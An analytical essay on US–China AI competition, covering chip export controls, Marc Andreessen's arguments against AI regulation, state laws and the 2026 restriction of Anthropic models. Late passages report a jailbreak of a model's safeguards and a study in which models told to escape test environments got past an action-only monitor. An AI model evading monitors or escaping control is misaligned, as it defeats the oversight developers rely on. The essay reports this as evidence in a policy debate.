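The Trump administration has moved between the two policies. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for that market under earlier American limits. Within months it allowed the sales again in return for a 15% fee, as Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discuss in the episode a16z republished. Trump's explanation, quoted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, was that the H20 was "essentially old" and that Huawei had a similar chip. Chinese companies may still want the H20 because Huawei can't make enough chips. But Miller and his colleagues also discuss why China publicly played down its interest, which would fit a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

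Both camps quickly claimed the episode as evidence. Nvidia said that "H20 export controls didn't slow China," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) replied that the controls seemed to be working until Huang lobbied against them, and that they were only ever meant as a "speed bump". Neither side could have learned much from a ban that lasted a few months, because Chinese labs could keep using the chips they already had.

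Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, gives a reason to sell that doesn't depend on the spread argument. The H20 is mainly useful for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. American policy had aimed to hold back China's frontier AI but not its wider economy. A ban on inference chips would make that distinction less clear and might provoke China, and a country that is already winning may prefer to avoid that risk. Leicht doesn't fully endorse this case, but China did have ways to retaliate. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks the administration softened its technology policy because Beijing's controls on rare earth exports had frightened it. If so, the later loosening had more to do with Chinese leverage than with any theory of how platforms win.

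In December 2025 the administration went much further and opened the way to sales of the H200. A speaker at a CFR briefing called the chip six times better than the best one then available to China, and said that China had no plans to match it for two years. The decision also set American chip buyers against Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business backed the GAIN Act, a bill that would give American customers priority over Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H200. Some analysts feared that Nvidia would supply China using manufacturing capacity that would otherwise have served Americans. If capacity is short, selling to China would directly slow the American build-out that Andreessen wants.

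By the middle of 2026 the rules were these:

- **Nvidia's Blackwell chips**, a more advanced line than the H200: Nvidia may not sell them to Chinese firms.
- **The H200 and a comparable AMD chip:** the Commerce Department decides on each shipment to China case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*.
- **Chips for the rest of the world:** the administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025 and had not replaced it by April 2026, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) records. A new federal programme promotes exports of American AI and excludes Chinese companies and technology.

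In June 2026 the government also briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. According to NCUSCR's *Open or Closed*, this was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item.

### One strong model, two readings

After DeepSeek released R1, opponents of controls could argue that the model had arrived even though America withheld its best chips, while supporters could argue that China was now so close that every extra chip mattered more. R1's release is consistent with both arguments, because nobody can observe how good the model would have been without the controls. R1 was also a poor test of the tighter rules, because DeepSeek trained the model underlying it on Nvidia's H800, another chip made for the Chinese market, which Washington did not ban until late 2023.

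The best evidence on the missing comparison comes from DeepSeek's founder, who said that the chip controls were his company's biggest constraint. He was in a position to know, and unlike Nvidia, he wasn't trying to persuade Washington. His remark shows that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but not that they hurt it enough to outweigh their drawbacks. A constraint can also teach a company to do more with less, as Andreessen thinks this one did.

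The same problem arose with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Besides the charge of distillation, Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios was confident that Moonshot had the chips, but "likely" shows that he was inferring what it did with them. Huang replied that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, so he disagreed about the remedy more than about the facts.

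If the allegation is true, Moonshot got around the controls. But it also means a leading Chinese lab went to some trouble to use American chips when it could have bought Huawei's, which supports the denial argument's claim that China cannot yet replace them. If Moonshot instead trained K3 on chips it was allowed to have, the model is stronger evidence against controls. Anyone who cites K3 as proof that controls fail therefore needs to say which chips they think it was trained on.

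The Thai detail also complicates the administration's position. A Chinese company that uses a data centre in Thailand doesn't have to smuggle chips into China, so Washington can stop it only by monitoring chips in third countries. The diffusion rule was an attempt to do that, and Sacks attacked it for driving those countries towards Huawei.

### Where Amodei differs

Dario Amodei fears Chinese dominance as much as Andreessen does, but he opposes selling top chips to China. His company, Anthropic, called the diffusion rule essential to winning the competition with China and curbing chip smuggling in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and asked the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave the reason in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*: "hardware is our advantage for the next several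 years". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the issue, since it competes with Moonshot for customers and with other buyers for chips.

Amodei and Andreessen differ most over how much the next several years will decide. Amodei expects AI to become extremely powerful soon, so for him a lead over China of even a year or two is very valuable, partly because it leaves room to slow down. He sees chip controls as the surest way to get that lead. Andreessen told Patel that AI is three years into what is probably a 30-year shift. Over that period, delaying China by two years matters much less than whose technology the world ends up using. This would explain why he hasn't joined Amodei in calling for controls, though he hasn't given it as his reason.

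However, Andreessen also thinks that Chinese spies can take whatever the American labs produce, and this belief favours denying chips to China. If he is right, keeping models secret protects very little, and the main thing America can still withhold is the computing power to train and run them.

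## How he uses competition with China against AI regulation

Andreessen is much clearer about regulation than about chips. He thinks rules on AI development help China, and his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Rules slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers will not follow American rules.
3. So each rule shrinks the American lead, and enough of them would hand it to China.
4. Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI, so it is worse than whatever the rules would prevent.

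The first three steps show only that a rule has a drawback, which legislators could weigh against its benefits. The fourth seems to make that drawback a reason to reject almost any rule. But a rule that delays American labs by a week makes Chinese dominance only slightly more likely, so the strength of the argument depends largely on how long the delay is.

### Baptists, bootleggers and startups

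Andreessen has another argument against regulation that doesn't depend on China. In the June 2023 essay on a16z's website, he borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's idea about who supports bans on alcohol. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drink ruined society, while bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, liked it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen says the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are companies that want rules to protect them from startups. Fortune (2023) reported that he expanded on the comparison on a podcast sponsored by a16z.

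His example of how this ends is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Andreessen says the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

He thinks the bootleggers win "even when the Baptists are right". This is a significant concession, because it means his theory is about who profits from a law, not whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, legislators could write a law that is harder to capture, such as one that exempts small companies.

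The theory that regulation mainly protects incumbents also predicts that the biggest AI companies will want it, but the record is mixed. Anthropic fits the prediction best. David Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Fortune (2025), though Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. TechCrunch's *Microsoft and a16z set aside differences* reported that Microsoft joined a16z in a plea against AI regulation.

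Andreessen uses startups to connect this argument to the rivalry with China. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue that America's technology, economy and military each strengthen the other two, and that startups ("Little Tech") have always been "the vanguard of American technology supremacy". They say incumbents use the government to keep startups out, so bad policy threatens the country as well as the founders.

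This argument works less well for frontier AI. The companies that train frontier models spend billions, and most AI startups build products on those models. A rule that applies only to frontier developers would therefore exempt most of Little Tech, and the contest with China might barely be affected by a rule that hurts small startups. Andreessen could answer that Anthropic and OpenAI were once startups too, and that some of today's startups will be training frontier models in a few years.

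### The fight over state laws

The California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophes such as mass deaths. Andreessen said on The a16z Show in January 2026 that a16z had fought it hard. He gave the example of an academic or hobbyist who releases a harmless model, which someone builds into a nuclear power plant five years later. He said the bill would have made the original developer liable if the plant melted down, and that this would have ended open source and academic research in AI.

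The example is misleading. The final bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, which excluded hobbyists and nearly all academics, and it required developers to take reasonable care but did not make them liable for every accident. His argument is stronger for a company like Meta, which would have stayed responsible for some modified versions of the models it published. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

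Andreessen also said California had copied the European Union's AI Act, which he thinks has largely killed AI development in Europe. As evidence, he cites Apple and Meta holding back AI features there. But Apple blamed a European competition law for its delay, and Meta's trouble was with data protection regulators. European rules did delay products, but Europe was well behind in AI before the AI Act came into force in August 2024. The Act also mostly sorts uses of AI by risk. a16z's own policy staff take a similar approach in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, which calls for rules on harmful use and not on model development.

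By January 2026 a16z was tracking about 1,200 state AI bills from both parties. Most bills never become law, but Andreessen's complaint is reasonable in principle, because no AI company operates in only one state and fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. He wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Andreessen conceded that the moratorium had probably gone too far, partly because it would have blocked some rules that states should be able to make.

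The patchwork of state laws can't be Andreessen's main objection, because a strict national law would also end it and he had earlier fought federal proposals too. He was pleased that Washington now had little interest in anything that would "prevent us from beating China". He thought DeepSeek had improved the mood there, because a country can debate restrictions more easily when it is "the only game in town" than when it is racing a competitor.

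a16z has also spent money on the issue. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The fund, Leading the Future, also had the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which is awkward for a campaign in the name of Little Tech. Johnston, whose group is a critic of the industry, also credits a16z with pushing successfully for an executive order against state AI laws. A president can tell officials to challenge such laws in court, but it generally takes Congress to override them.

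### The June 2026 withdrawal

In the January talk, Andreessen called the risk of ruinous federal legislation "very low". On 12 June, without any new legislation, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it shut the models off for everyone.

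thezvi, in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, sets out the two sides' accounts. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable is a version with safeguards for the public. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find them too. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* quotes a security executive who read the report on the jailbreak, by researchers at Amazon, and thought it would help defenders more than attackers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

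Andreessen's response was unclear. On 13 June he published a long satirical post on X that exaggerated the case against AI regulation and then the case for it. Coinlive, relying on the news outlet Odaily, reported that he reached no single conclusion. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, asked him to say plainly whether he supported export controls on model weights. According to Ball, Andreessen considered the controls "based", internet slang for admirable, because they hurt people he hated or had failed to invest in. Ball was angry at the time and quoted only that word, so his account is weak evidence that Andreessen approved. But Andreessen doesn't appear to have condemned the order, though he could easily have done so.

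Others who dislike AI regulation criticized the June order. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst with no sympathy for Anthropic's politics, called it "truly outrageous" and said America was moving backwards. The silence is also hard to reconcile with what Horowitz said in 2024, when he and Andreessen explained their support for Trump on a podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. Horowitz said Trump had told them that AI was very scary but that America had to win because a Chinese victory would be very bad. Horowitz agreed, and added that the government should regulate problems when they happen and not try to anticipate them. The June order regulated a problem before it had happened. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Ball argued that the country now had a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew.

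The case is a problem for the China argument because the government restricted an American model for the sort of reason Andreessen gives for caring about AI. If AI will decide which country dominates the world, officials have good reason to treat it as a strategic asset and control who can use it. Andreessen recognized this in 2024, when he told Khosla that anyone who compares AI to the atomic bomb should want to nationalize the labs. He can avoid this conclusion by saying AI is an ordinary technology, but a Chinese lead would then seem less frightening too.

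The order also worked against his aim of spreading American AI. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* says that governments, including American allies, saw that Washington could suddenly cut off their access and began discussing how to avoid depending on it. That risk gives them a reason to prefer models they can download, many of the best of which are Chinese.

### Kimi K3 and approval before release

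In July Sacks cited Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an argument against Anthropic's proposal that Congress let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks said America was "tying itself in knots" with plans for federal approval and bans on new data centres. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote in the post, which Axios reported.

K3 is poor evidence for that. Developers spend months preparing a model of that size, and Congress had not passed Anthropic's proposal, so approval rules can't explain how Moonshot caught up. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned what America was getting for a trillion dollars of investment. Kratsios's charges of distillation and banned chips are another possible explanation. Sacks's post is better as a warning,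 since a Chinese lab could keep releasing models while American labs waited for approval. But he had defended the June order on safety grounds, and that order made an American company wait for the government's permission, even if he could say it dealt with one specific flaw.

In August Sacks called Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but foreign companies that make regulated products such as aircraft or medicines usually have to meet American standards to sell in America. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights doesn't need American approval, so the comparison only partly answers Sacks.

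### How much delay would matter

There is little sign that rules have slowed the American labs much so far. California replaced SB 1047 with a milder law, SB 53, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. American labs went on to release their strongest models yet, but because SB 53 requires little more than disclosure, this doesn't show how stricter rules would affect them. The clearest case of a delay is the June order, which took two models off the market for 18 days. That is at most a tenth of the six-to-nine-month lead Dan Wang estimates America has, and the order mainly affected customers, not the training of the next model.

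Some regulatory delays grow over time, while others stay the same length. If regulators made labs wait a month before each release, customers would get every model a month late, but a lab could train its next model during the wait, so it would stay about a month behind where it would have been. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would put a lab six months behind after five years.

In the September 2026 essay that Bauschard criticizes, Amodei tied any slowdown to the size of the American lead. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Andreessen's inference is strong here, because three such waits would use up six to nine months, the whole lead that Wang estimates, if the labs got nothing done in the meantime.

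Andreessen does not appear to have replied to either proposal. Given his views on Chinese espionage, he would probably say that America has no secure lead to give up. But if Chinese labs depend on copying American ones, a rule that delays an American model also delays the copy. The third step of his argument depends on China continuing to advance while America waits, but he has often described China as a very fast follower. That may be changing, since K3 came first in one coding comparison.

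### China's rules and the autumn talks

China has strict AI rules of its own, though it won't follow American ones. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and the output must reflect "core socialist values". Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government approved it. So China already had something like the approval system that Sacks says would make America lose the AI race.

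Those rules evidently didn't stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from getting close to the frontier. The rules may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without them. They apply mainly to public services inside China and mostly concern political content, so a lab can train a model without waiting for approval. China's experience shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, but it doesn't show that every kind of rule would do little to slow companies down.

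Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and their talks gave a little evidence that China might accept limits on more than speech. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control. This doesn't commit either country to slow down, and without a way to check compliance, Andreessen could reasonably dismiss it. But if China's government is as determined to control its population as he believes, it has a motive to agree, because it should be especially afraid of AI that nobody controls.

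### If losing control is a real danger

Many of Andreessen's critics think a faster race would endanger both countries, including the winner. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could escape its developers' control, and that the damage would reach both countries whichever one built it. Developers need time to test such systems and learn how to control them, but in a race they gain an advantage by spending less time on this work, which pushes their rivals to hurry too.

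Amodei would use part of a lead over China to be more cautious, while Andreessen wants to build as fast as possible however large the lead is. Andreessen's position makes sense only if there is nothing to be cautious about.

In the 2023 essay, Andreessen calls the idea of killer AI a category error. He also argues that it is unscientific, because its supporters can't say what would prove them wrong or how we would know that we were "getting into a danger zone". He compares them to an apocalyptic cult. In 2026 he still thought that many common fears about technology came from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity, according to a16z's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026).

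The cult comparison is irrelevant to whether the fear is correct, but the demand for testable claims was fair in 2023. Researchers can now test some of those claims. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which developers rely on to see what a model is doing. When the institute told recent models to escape from weak test environments, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. They were following instructions, so this is evidence of ability, not of an inclination to escape. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, however, happened to a real company.

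These faults show that AI is "controlled by people", as Andreessen described it in 2023, only if developers achieve that control with each new model. They don't show that AI will try to kill people, and Andreessen could say that engineers will fix them as they have fixed others. But if developers sometimes fail, he can't treat the danger as zero, and the fourth step of his inference requires him to compare two risks, which he has never done.

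### What a16z stands to gain

Andreessen has a financial interest in opposing AI regulation, because rules can slow the growth of the companies that his firm, a16z, invests in. That interest is a reason to check whether he stretches his argument about China to cover rules that have little to do with China. It doesn't make the argument wrong, just as Anthropic's interest in rules that burden its competitors doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

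Johnston's survey of 18 of a16z's most notorious investments includes a company that runs fake social media accounts to promote products, AI companion apps linked to suicide, and a tool for cheating in job interviews. Johnston picked the worst cases, so they aren't typical of what a16z funds. But the firm has a financial reason to oppose a state law protecting children from companion apps, because it invests in them. Competition with China gives almost no reason to oppose such a law, since it would hardly slow the training of frontier models.

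Money explains the June withdrawal less well. An order that can switch off a leading model overnight threatens AI companies in general, including those a16z has invested in, so Andreessen should have protested if his motive was purely financial. Techdirt's explanation is that he and Horowitz value their access to Trump more than any particular policy. Andreessen may also have objected in private, which would be easier for him as an adviser to the President.
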